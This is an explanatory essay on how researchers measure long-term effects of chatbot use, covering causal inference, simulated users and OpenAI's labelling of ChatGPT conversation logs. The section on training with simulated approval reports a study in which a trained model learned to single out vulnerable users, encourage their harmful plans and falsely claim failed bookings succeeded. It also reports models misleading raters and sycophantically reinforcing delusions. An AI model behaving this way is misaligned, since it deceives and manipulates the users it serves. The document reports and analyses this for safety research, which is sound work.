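# What studies can and cannot show about the long-term effects of chatbot use on users

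## What would it take to show that a chatbot changes its users over time?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots people now use, including ChatGPT, run on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce plausible continuations of text. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and talking to chatbots has since become an everyday activity. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of adults in the United States and more than half in the United Kingdom reported using AI daily.

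Some people have been talking to chatbots for years about their work, health and marriages, and researchers want to know how this affects them. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) sort the possible harms into four kinds: harms to feelings and relationships, to thinking skills, to beliefs, and to clinical mental health. Chatbot use could also have good effects. For example, a shy person might practise conversation and get better at it. Researchers are interested in long-horizon effects, good or bad, which are changes in a user that build up or persist over many conversations, across weeks, months or years. Feeling cheerful for ten minutes after a funny reply is not a long-horizon effect.

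### From one message to the next

A turn is one message from the user or the chatbot. A conversation is an unbroken run of turns (Mitchell and colleagues call it a session). Within a conversation, the model receives the earlier turns with each new message, so its tenth reply can depend on the user's first message. After the conversation ends, the model normally no longer receives that text. Many products therefore use stored memory, in which the software saves notes about the user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations.

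To train a model, a developer adjusts the numbers inside it that determine its replies, partly by rewarding the kinds of reply that people prefer. Chatting with the model doesn't change those numbers unless the developer later trains a model on the user's messages or on ratings of the replies.

The spacing of conversations matters as well as their content. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who raises signs of poor mental health ten times. The user may just be curious if this happens in a single conversation, but it looks much more worrying when spread over ten weekly conversations, even though the amount of text is about the same.

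A little notation helps to keep track of who is affecting whom. Write u(t) for the user's state at step t: mood, beliefs, skills, habits, whatever about the person might matter. Then:

- u(t) produces a message, x(t);
- the model replies with y(t), working from x(t), the earlier turns and any stored memory;
- the next state, u(t+1), depends on u(t), on y(t) and on the rest of the person's life;
- u(t+1) produces the next message, x(t+1).

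A step can be a turn, a conversation or a week, depending on the question. Events outside the chatbot also affect users, and they may be why someone wrote cheerfully in May and bleakly in November.

A company can store x(t) and y(t), but nobody observes the underlying state u(t) directly. Researchers have to infer it from questionnaires or behaviour, which measure different things. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats asking a chatbot for advice more often as a change in use and lower satisfaction with human relationships as a self-reported outcome, and neither can substitute for the other.

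Researchers have already modeled versions of this cycle mathematically. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) represents the user's state as one number, the probability she assigns to some claim. In each round she states a view, a sycophantic chatbot picks the reply that will most raise her confidence in it, and she updates her probability. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a statistical model to 390,447 real messages from the chats of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. It estimates four influences: the chatbot on the person, the person on the chatbot, and each on its own later messages. Because the chatbot's earlier messages are part of its input, y(t) can directly affect y(t+1), and the conversation can change a lot even if the person does not.

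### Four claims

"Chatbots change people over time" can mean at least four things:

1. Use changes the user. With a different y(t), or no reply at all, u(t+1) would have been different.
2. The change lasts or accumulates. The difference is still there, or has grown, many steps later.
3. The changed user sends the model different messages. Because u(t+1) is different, so is x(t+1).
4. Training has made the model produce such changes. A model with different training would have left its users as they were, or changed them in some other way.

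Evidence for one of these can leave the others unresolved. On persistence, Mehta and colleagues point out that influences accumulate when each one lasts until the next arrives. If every daily chat shifts a person's mood by one unit and half of the accumulated shift fades overnight, the total never exceeds two units. If only one per cent fades overnight, the total climbs for about a year towards a hundred. The first chat has the same effect in both cases, so measuring that effect precisely does not distinguish them. Researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly over a long period, follow a comparison group for just as long, and preferably measure again after use has stopped. The ChatGPT trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lasted four weeks, so it has no data on later months.

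To explain why a user's messages change over time, researchers need data on both the user and the messages, because message length alone doesn't distinguish between the possible causes. Messages may grow longer because the user has become attached to the chatbot, or because she has a dissertation due. They may grow shorter because stored memory spares her from explaining her situation again.

A chatbot's replies can change people even if the model wasn't trained to have that effect. To test whether training is responsible, researchers would have to compare models that were trained differently and are talking to similar users. If training rewards replies that people like, and people who are growing attached like more of what they read, training could favour attachment without the developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that current training methods count people's immediate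 preferences but ignore how those preferences may deteriorate over time. Their criticism is a reason to test for this effect, but it isn't evidence that the effect has occurred.

In a feedback loop, a chatbot's replies change the user, who then sends different messages. Such a loop can exist only if claims 1 and 3 are true. Theories in which models shape the messages they later receive, from the same user or from users in general, assume both claims, and some also assume claim 4.

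### What counts as an effect

Suppose that Ana starts using a companion chatbot, designed for friendship or emotional support, in January. In June she fills in a loneliness questionnaire scored from 1 to 4, where 4 is loneliest. Let L₁ be her score, and L₀ the score she would have had in June without the chatbot. The causal effect of the chatbot on Ana's loneliness is L₁ − L₀. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls L₁ and L₀ counterfactual outcomes. Only L₁ can be observed. Ana's January score can't be used in place of L₀, because five months of ordinary life would have changed it anyway.

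In *Tailored to you*, participants in every experimental group reported feeling closer to the chatbot over repeated sessions, and the increase was similar across groups. Whatever differed between the groups therefore cannot explain the increase. It could come from talking to a chatbot at all or from familiarity with the task. Comparing the groups does not show which, because every group used a chatbot.

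The effect also depends on the alternative. *Causal Inference* points out that "the effect of aspirin" has no meaning until someone specifies the dose, the duration and what the patient would do otherwise. For Ana, the alternative might be no chatbot, a blander chatbot, or an hour on the phone to her sister, and each gives a different L₀.

Since nobody can observe both scores for one person, researchers aim for the average of L₁ − L₀ over a group. The tempting shortcut is to compare people who use chatbots with people who do not. What that comparison yields is a sum:

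users' average − non-users' average = effect on the users + the gap that would have existed anyway

In an invented example, users average 2.6 on the loneliness scale and non-users average 2.1, but the users would have averaged 2.7 without the chatbot. The chatbot has made them 0.1 less lonely. They are still 0.5 lonelier than the non-users because they would have been 0.6 lonelier without it. Reporting the 0.5 difference as harm done by the chatbot would get the direction of its effect wrong.

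Random assignment removes the gap because it puts lonely people, night-shift workers and the recently divorced in both groups in similar proportions, along with people who have traits that nobody thought to measure. The group without the chatbot then shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without it. *Causal Inference* calls such groups exchangeable, meaning that the researchers could expect the same result if they had given the chatbot to the other group instead. This holds on average and in large groups, but with twenty people, chance can easily put most of the lonely ones in one group.

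An average can also hide effects on individuals. The same textbook describes an imaginary population of 20 in which a treatment harms six people and helps six others, so the average effect is zero. A finding of no average effect from chatbot use would be compatible with the same pattern.

Giving each person a month with the chatbot and a month without it, in turn, is poorly suited to measuring long-term effects. *Causal Inference* lists the assumptions this design needs, and one of them is that nothing carries over from the first period into the second. The design therefore works best for effects that vanish quickly, which are of least interest here, because a long-term effect would carry over.

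### How a comparison goes wrong

A confounder affects both chatbot use and the outcome, and so produces an association between them that use did not cause. Losing a job, for example, gives a person more time to chat and good reason to feel low. If a researcher records who has lost a job, she can compare heavier and lighter users separately among people who lost a job and people who didn't. She can't do this for confounders she didn't record.

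Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether, how and how much to use a chatbot. If a man who finds parties exhausting downloads a companion app and his sociable neighbour does not, the two differed before he used it. The outcome can also cause the use, as when loneliness leads people to download the app. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which rests on a one-time survey of chatbot users, gives this reverse causation and remaining confounding as reasons it cannot establish cause. Mehta and colleagues could check whether a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the person's next ones. They say that this kind of ordering in time is necessary but not sufficient for causation. For example, a week without sleep could lead to a run of delusional messages from both the person and the chatbot. An experiment would be better evidence, but they judge that running one would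 be unethical.

Researchers can also spoil a randomized experiment by choosing which participants to compare using a post-treatment variable. This is anything measured after assignment that the assigned condition may have altered, such as minutes of use. Imagine 100 people assigned to a voice chatbot and 100 to a text chatbot, with 20 lonely people in each group, and suppose that neither chatbot affects loneliness. Because typing takes more effort than talking, only the 20 lonely people in the text group chat for more than ten minutes a day, while in the voice group the 20 lonely people and 30 others do. A researcher who compares only these heavy users finds that 100 per cent are lonely in the text group and 40 per cent in the voice group, and wrongly concludes that voice reduces loneliness. This error could arise in practice, since people with voice chatbots in the trial by Fang and colleagues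 did spend more time per day on them than people with text.

Adjusting for minutes of use in a statistical model has the same problem as discarding the light users. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) shows that the resulting error can have any size and either direction. It also found some form of the practice in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals, so chatbot researchers may make the same mistake.

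A mediator is a variable through which a cause is thought to produce its effect. If Ana grows lonelier because a companion chatbot takes up her evenings and she sees her friends less, then time with friends is the mediator. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes that sustained companionship with an AI reduces human contact, which in turn lowers well-being. Every mediator is also a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the treatment can affect. Even if a trial randomly assigns Ana to use the chatbot, it doesn't randomly assign how much time she spends with friends, so the link between that time and her loneliness is still open to confounding.

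Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, can also distort the results. Suppose a study randomly assigns half its participants a warm chatbot and half a curt one. If the loneliest people in the curt group get nothing out of it and stop answering the questionnaires, those who remain will be less lonely on average, making the warm chatbot look harmful by comparison. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) surveyed the same people several times, but the most sceptical and disengaged users were under-represented in later rounds, which may have exaggerated the attachment it found.

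### The designs

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering evidence: randomised trials, field studies (including studies of stored logs of real conversations) and simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the human side. Surveys repeated over time and natural experiments are two other ways. A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control, such as a regional outage, that changes some people's chatbot use for reasons unrelated to their own state.

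The trials are short. Those that Mitchell and colleagues cite run for three or four weeks. They also cite a 12-week study by Skjuve and colleagues, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes it as interviews and surveys with 28 people who were already using Replika, a companion chatbot, so it was a repeated survey rather than a trial. A study's length in weeks can also overstate how much time people spent with the chatbot. In an earlier study described in the same paper, 118 people had seven five-minute chats over three weeks, or 35 minutes each.

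| Design | What it varies | What it observes | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | The model, the imagined user and the situation, as the researcher likes | Messages and replies, with no person behind them | Usually a few conversations |
| Conversation logs | Nothing; people choose their own use | Real messages and replies | As long as the records run |
| Surveys repeated over time | Nothing; people choose their own use | People's own answers at each round, with the time between rounds unobserved | Weeks or months, sometimes in only two rounds |
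| Natural experiments | Access to a chatbot, or its behaviour, through an outside event | Whatever records exist from before and after the event | As long as those records run |
| Randomised trials | The condition that chance assigns, such as voice or text | Questionnaire answers, often with the conversations as well | Typically three or four weeks |

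## What can conversations with simulated users establish?

In a study with a simulated user, a language model plays the human in a conversation with the chatbot under test, and a researcher scores the result. No person takes part, so the method is inexpensive and nobody can get hurt. Any change in the "user" over the conversation is therefore a change in text that a language model wrote.

### How such a study works

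Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used simulated users to count how often chatbots behave as if they were human, for example by claiming to have feelings. Their study had four steps:

1. **Situations.** The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A language model rewrote each one to fit eight situations involving friendship, life coaching, careers or everyday planning. This gave 960 opening messages.
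2. **Instructions.** The simulated user, played by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, received a description of the situation, its own opening message, rules about tone and length, and reminders to stay in its role.
3. **Conversation.** The chatbot under test answered the opening message. The simulated user then wrote its next message on the basis of the conversation so far, and the two continued until each had written five.
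4. **Scoring.** Three other language models, known as judges, checked every reply for 13 human-like behaviours. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it. For a fourteenth, the use of "I" and similar pronouns, a simple word count was enough.

The four chatbots tested, all from 2024, behaved similarly, showing a lot of empathy and validation. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second reply or later, so a test that sent only single messages would have missed them.

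Human-like behaviours also came in clusters. If one reply contained such a behaviour, the next was more likely than usual to contain one too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the behaviours may establish a pattern in the conversation, but the topic could also be a confounder, even with simulated users. The calculation pools all the conversations, and a conversation that opens with a question about the chatbot's childhood may draw human-like claims in reply after reply, even if the earlier claims have no influence on the later ones.

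The researchers then tested whether their scores reflected how human-like a chatbot seems to people. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the human-like behaviours and the other to show few. People who talked to the first version rated it more human-like (4 against 3.25 on a five-point scale) and were more likely to describe it in words that suit a person. So the behaviours the judges counted affect how human a chatbot seems, at least after one short conversation.

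This check supports the scoring but provides little evidence about the simulated user. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the human-likeness of both sides in 290 simulated conversations. The simulated user scored 4.46 out of 5, and the chatbots scored 3.47. However, the sample included no real users, so the crowdworkers were comparing the simulated user only with chatbots. A simulated user can seem human and still write things that few people would write.

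### Thirty days on a fixed script

Little can build up over five exchanges. Researchers who study delusions have tried longer conversations, because each chatbot reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole encourages a false belief.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, wrote a month of daily messages, 30 in all, from an invented man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins with mildly strange experiences and ends close to psychosis, and the chatbot becomes part of his delusion. In late 2025 they sent the same messages in the same order to 15 models. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a scale from taking the message at face value to consistently treating it as a mental health problem. The researchers also recorded every reply that advised the man to use chatbots less or stop using them.

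| Models | First treated the messages as a possible clinical problem | Days with advice to cut down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Days 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

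Recognising the problem did not always lead to acting on it. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently treating the messages as a clinical matter, but it never suggested that the man step away from the chatbot, and it kept presenting itself as his helper. Earlier recognition isn't always better. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction on day 3 as premature, since the man had reported only mild oddities by then.

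These are real differences between the replies of 15 models to the same text, but they cannot include any effect on a user, because in a fixed script the user's next message, x(t+1), does not depend on the chatbot's reply, y(t). Claude Haiku 4.5 advised the man to step away on 28 of the 30 days, and each time his next message ignored the advice. From day 4 onwards, the test therefore shows what the model writes to somebody who ignores it. A real person might have taken the advice, argued, or moved to a chatbot that agreed with him.

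The study also simulates a month only in a limited sense. Each model had one long conversation, and unless the software adds dates, the model would have received much the same input if the researchers had sent all 30 messages in an afternoon. Nothing happened to the man between messages except what the script reported.

A language model that plays the user can at least respond to what the chatbot writes. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes simulated users, built from real people's past Reddit posts, that talk to three chatbots while the researchers track delusion-related language. But how much the chatbot's replies affect a simulated user depends on the model playing that user. If the simulated user's language becomes more delusional over the conversation, the chatbot may have caused the change, or the model may drift that way with any partner. Pairing the same simulated user with several chatbots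 can help separate these possibilities, but it can't show how much the language of the person who wrote the Reddit posts would have changed.

It is unclear how well researchers can check whether simulated users are realistic. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated a sample of simulated messages for distress and delusional content, and compared their ratings with what the simulation was meant to produce. They read each message without the rest of the conversation, which is a sensible way to test whether a message sounds distressed but does not test whether the messages follow one another as they would if a real person were becoming ill. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) takes the themes of its 16 cases, each 12 turns long, from reports of real incidents, but the researchers wrote the course of events. *DelusionEval* (2026) lists several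 earlier tests with simulated delusions and notes that none of them used real conversations between users and chatbots, although such conversations exist.

### Training a model on simulated approval

The tests above leave the chatbot as it is. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to train one. Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, and the researchers wanted to know what a model might learn from them. They set up four kinds of conversation:

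- In therapy talk, the user describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and wants encouragement.
- In booking assistance, the user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking software fails and only the chatbot can see the error.
- In action advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful and may go on to do it.
- In political questions, the user's own opinion is clear from the question.

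One language model wrote about 128,000 starting situations. The model in training, a small one called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied to them. Another language model then took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Since a language model assigns a probability to every possible rating, the researchers could use the average rating, weighted by those probabilities, as the reward:

reward = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10)

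For example, if the rating model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 8 and 0.4 to a rating of 5, the reward is 6.8. The software labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down". Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated model then had new conversations, and the process repeated.

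The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds of further training, it was doing harmful things that earned high ratings. In therapy talk, one simulated user was a pharmacist considering taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory. In booking assistance, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through. In action advice, it left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering.

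In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would prefer honest advice, so they varied the share of "gameable" users, those who could be won over by harmful replies. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their background notes and encourage their bad habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

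The notes described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent, which may have revealed that they could be gamed. But the researchers got the same kind of result when the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. They also gave both groups identical starting situations, so the model had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It was then less accurate, and 75 per cent of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with the others.

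Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little in therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

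The harmful replies in the simulations by Williams and colleagues partly reflect the researchers' own choices. They chose the instructions for the rating model, those instructions led it to rate harmful replies highly, and training favoured the replies with high ratings. They also acknowledge that some of the set-up is artificial: the booking software always fails, and users who do the harmful thing tend to enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. Still, nobody instructed the model to treat 2 per cent of users differently, or to steer people away from booking once a filter had caught its deceptive replies. It learned both in training. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. A simulation is enough for that, provided that some real users do reward harmful replies. The researchers also cite a concurrent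 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their human raters on factual and coding questions.

The experiment has less to do with lasting change in users than the paper's title might suggest. Most therapy conversations ended after a single exchange and a rating from the simulated user. Users who could be gamed had that trait from the start. The user could act differently because of a reply only in the action-advice conversations, where another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead and the software used that estimate to draw the outcome at random. The authors chose "feedback gaming" over the existing term "feedback tampering" partly because "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as a change in somebody's preferences. They also tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but it was unstable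 and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

The experiment shows that an incentive to please users can lead a model to produce manipulative replies, even if no developer wants this. Determining whether the training of released models has had the same effect requires evidence about those models.

### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

The most direct way to test simulated users is to give them and real people the same task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this with τ-bench, a test in which a chatbot works as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop, normally with a simulated customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks, with the same agent, using 31 different simulators.

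The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike. They handed over all their details at once, where a person would start with something vague, and they rarely complained when the agent got something wrong. The figures for GPT-4o, a widely used model, give an idea of the differences:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
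| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To summarise such differences, the researchers scored each feature as twice the smaller value divided by the sum of the two values, times 100, so identical values score 100. For politeness, GPT-4o gets 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48. They grouped these scores into four aspects of behaviour and averaged them with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matched its success rate with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings matched people's ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall. Groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another.

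These habits made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. Language models also rated the service generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's ratings of how human-like the agent was by 55 per cent of the rating scale, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete. This matters for training on simulated approval, which uses this kind of rating as the reward.

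Better models did not reliably make better simulated users, and telling a simulator what it was doing wrong did not help much either. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to one model's instructions and tested it on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human conversations in this comparison were also a little artificial, because the participants were paid to act out a customer's problem. Someone who had really lost the money they paid for a flight might be much less polite.

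*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with one of nine chatbots on a maths problem or a piece of writing, then rated the chatbot. Simulated users with basic instructions were again wordy, averaging about 90 words per message in the maths task, compared with 16 for people. The researchers then gave each simulated user a detailed profile of the person it was imitating, including what they knew and how they reacted to suggestions. With the best profiles, messages in the maths task averaged about 24 words. Chatbots' ratings in conversations with simulated users also matched people's ratings more closely. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing, where 1 would mean the same ranking. A simulated maths conversation cost 9 cents, compared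 with $5.33 for a human one.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Dou and colleagues mainly asked whether simulated users rank chatbots correctly, and a simulator can do that even if its success rates are wrong. For example, a simulator that overstates every chatbot's success rate by ten percentage points still ranks them correctly. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two maths tutors, but finding out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier requires measuring the size and direction of a change in the user, which neither study did.

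The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulated users were supposed to reproduce. This is fair if the aim is to rerun a known person's conversation with a new chatbot. But a profile can't be built this way for a conversation that hasn't happened yet, and one based on somebody's first week with a companion chatbot may not describe that person well in month ten. People also vary a lot. In Dou and colleagues' study, two participants who wrote on the same topic with the same chatbot gave it different ratings 78.5 per cent of the time.

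Simulated conversations can therefore produce the same ratings as real ones even when simulated users behave differently from real users. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulation has concurrent validity if it leads to the same verdict on a chatbot as real conversations do, and content validity if the simulated conversations resemble the real ones. Researchers have mostly tested concurrent validity. To test content validity, Liu and colleagues took about 1,000 real conversations on subjects ranging from travel plans to mental health, had simulated users attempt the same tasks, and compared the two sets on eight dimensions, including intent, feedback, emotion and errors.

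Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation. Six of the seven simulated users were ordinary language models given instructions, and they wrote between 309 and 2,102 words. The seventh, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote 90. Simulated users tended to give more positive feedback, express joy more often, and reveal more about their relationships, past and plans than real users did.

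That last difference is a problem for research on long-term effects. A person who tells a chatbot more and more about her family may be growing attached to it. If a simulated user talks about its invented family in the first conversation, there is little room for such disclosure to increase, and any increase may be an artifact of the simulator.

### A simulated year

If a simulator passed all of these tests, could researchers learn the long-term effects of chatbot use by having it talk to a chatbot for a simulated year?

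One obstacle to studying long-term effects with simulated users is that they have no life between conversations. A real person's job, sleep and friends may strengthen or cancel the chatbot's effect. If she spends her evenings with a companion chatbot, her friends may stop inviting her out, or one of them may visit her. A researcher can write such events into the simulation or ask a language model to invent them. But then the result depends on how often friends visit in the simulation, which is close to what the study was supposed to find out.

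Small errors in a simulator can also add up over many conversations. If real people's loneliness did not change with use, but a simulated user's rose by 0.01 points per conversation on a scale from 1 to 4, the simulated user would go from the bottom of the scale to the top in 300 conversations. No comparison of single conversations would detect an error that small. A simulator that returns to its original instructions at the start of each conversation could instead hide an effect that would build up in a person.

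Asking the simulated user how it feels does not solve this problem. If it fills in a loneliness questionnaire after its simulated year, its answers are a language model's guess about what such a person would say. That guess may draw on stories and news reports about lonely people and chatbots, in which case the questionnaire would measure what people have written about the effect. Those accounts might be right, but the answers wouldn't be independent evidence for them.

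Researchers could test a simulated year by comparing it with a real one. They would need people's messages over the whole year, as well as the repeated measurements and comparison group that any study of lasting effects requires. The human data in the comparisons above consist only of single conversations, which Dou and colleagues name as a limitation of their own work. Even for academic search, where a typical session has about five queries, Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) call the validation of simulated users an open problem in *Sim4IA-Bench*, partly because few public datasets link real sessions with simulated ones. Without a record of a real year, a simulation's agreement with human data on a 20-minute maths problem is weak evidence that its results for the end of a year are accurate.

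### Tests nobody could run on people

Simulated users are better suited to a narrower job. For a given kind of harm, the share of users whom a chatbot affects is roughly a product of three quantities:

share affected = share who send such messages × share of those who get a harmful reply × share of those whom the reply changes

Simulations can estimate how often a chatbot responds harmfully to a given kind of message. Suppose that a chatbot encourages a delusion in one out of ten simulated conversations, and that every such reply does lasting harm. If one user in 100 sends messages like the simulated ones, the chatbot harms one user in 1,000. If one in 100,000 does, it harms one in a million. The simulation's results would be the same in both cases. Records of real conversations can help estimate how many users send such messages, but finding out how often the replies do lasting harm requires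 measurements of people.

Researchers who use simulated users could reply that the second quantity is worth having and that, for some harms, it cannot ethically be measured in people. No ethics board should let a researcher send a man in the early stages of psychosis to 15 chatbots to see which of them makes him worse. Williams and colleagues similarly explain that they did not use real people because they would have had to release a series of increasingly manipulative models and collect users' ratings. A developer can also run simulations before release, when a model's harmful behavior has not yet reached anyone.

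Researchers can also repeat simulated conversations, sending the same script or set of instructions to every model, and to the same model many times. A real person can't live through the same month twice. Researchers don't always use this advantage. Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model. Claude Opus 4.1 abruptly began treating the man's messages as a clinical problem on day 21, but without further runs nobody can tell whether it would do so at the same point again. Sterna and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to the conversations they observed.

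Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing chatbots broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of the tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. This seems right for customer service, where it is also affordable. For delusions or self-harm, the ethical objection that led researchers to simulate users also rules out most of the testing with people, so these simulations are both the hardest to replace and the hardest to validate.

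## What do records of real conversations show, and whom do they leave out?

Researchers can use conversation logs to measure how often people send the worrying kinds of message, which simulations cannot show. The people in the logs are not acting out a researcher's task, and the logs can cover months of use. But a popular chatbot produces far more text than anyone could read, and much of it is private, so the largest studies use language models to label it.

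### How OpenAI labelled three million conversations

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for emotional content in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, then a new feature for spoken conversation, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing.

The labels came from 25 classifiers. Each one is a written question that a language model answers about a piece of conversation. They work in two tiers:

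1. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence.
2. Twenty narrow classifiers look for something specific. Twelve concern the user's messages (does she seek emotional support?), six concern the chatbot's messages (does it use a pet name such as "honey"?), and two concern an exchange between them.

The software runs a narrow classifier only if a related broad one has returned a yes, and otherwise records a no. As a result, the team ran about 36 million classifications, or 12 per conversation instead of 25. It also means that the narrow classifiers can't correct a miss by the broad ones. If a user calls the chatbot her best friend halfway through a recipe and the broad classifiers miss it, the conversation gets no label for affection.

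In the standard version, a narrow classifier checks each message separately, and one flagged message is enough to label the whole conversation. Longer conversations are therefore more likely to be labelled by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100, the chance of a false label is about 10 per cent for a conversation of 10 messages and 63 per cent for one of 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this error alone could make them look more emotional than other users.

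Phang and colleagues devised an adjustment. Suppose the classifier has judged N messages and said yes to m of them. The adjusted score is the chance that a random sample of K judgements would include at least one yes, where K is the number of messages in a conversation of standard length:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If K is 10, a conversation with one yes in 100 messages scores 0.1 instead of 1. The researchers tried this on conversations from the randomised trial they published alongside the log analysis. The overall pattern stayed similar, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's.

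The main results use unadjusted scores. For the 3 million platform conversations, the team also had the language model judge each conversation as a whole. Separate errors then don't add up in the same way, but a longer transcript still contains more passages to misread, and the researchers did not test the adjustment there.

The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 users. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend had a larger share of conversations labelled as affectionate or support-seeking. So the labels reflect real differences between groups of users, even if any single label may be wrong.

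### A few people have most of the emotional conversations

The study compared a random sample of voice users with heavy voice users. The heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and triggered some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

The researchers then looked at about 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80 per cent of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most people triggered most classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1 per cent of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in over half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people who talked most about their problems were not necessarily those the chatbot called "honey".

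Classifier errors could more easily distort the exact rates than produce this concentration, because random errors would be spread across users. Systematic errors could still be concentrated in a few users, such as someone who rehearses a play with the chatbot every night.

If chatbots affect people mainly through emotional conversations, an average over all users could easily hide the effect. For example, if one user in 100 became lonelier by one point on a scale from 1 to 4 and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.01.

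The rates come from the main analysis, which covered only English conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, a narrow slice of ChatGPT use. If someone typed about her divorce and used voice for cooking, the analysis would include only the cooking conversations. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. The trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, gave no clear evidence of such a difference. Phang and colleagues suggest that the difference in the records reflects self-selection, with people who want emotional conversations choosing voice.

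The survey drew 4,076 responses in November 2024, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users answered in broadly the same way as the random sample. They were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

The questions appeared in a voluntary pop-up on the ChatGPT website, but voice mode had begun on mobile devices, so people who only spoke to ChatGPT on their phones would not have seen them. Among those who did, people embarrassed by their attachment might have closed the window and devoted users might have been keen to answer, which leaves the direction of the bias unclear.

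One question was whether ChatGPT had increased or decreased the user's desire to interact with other people. To answer correctly, users would have to know how sociable they would have been without ChatGPT.

### Three months with the heaviest users

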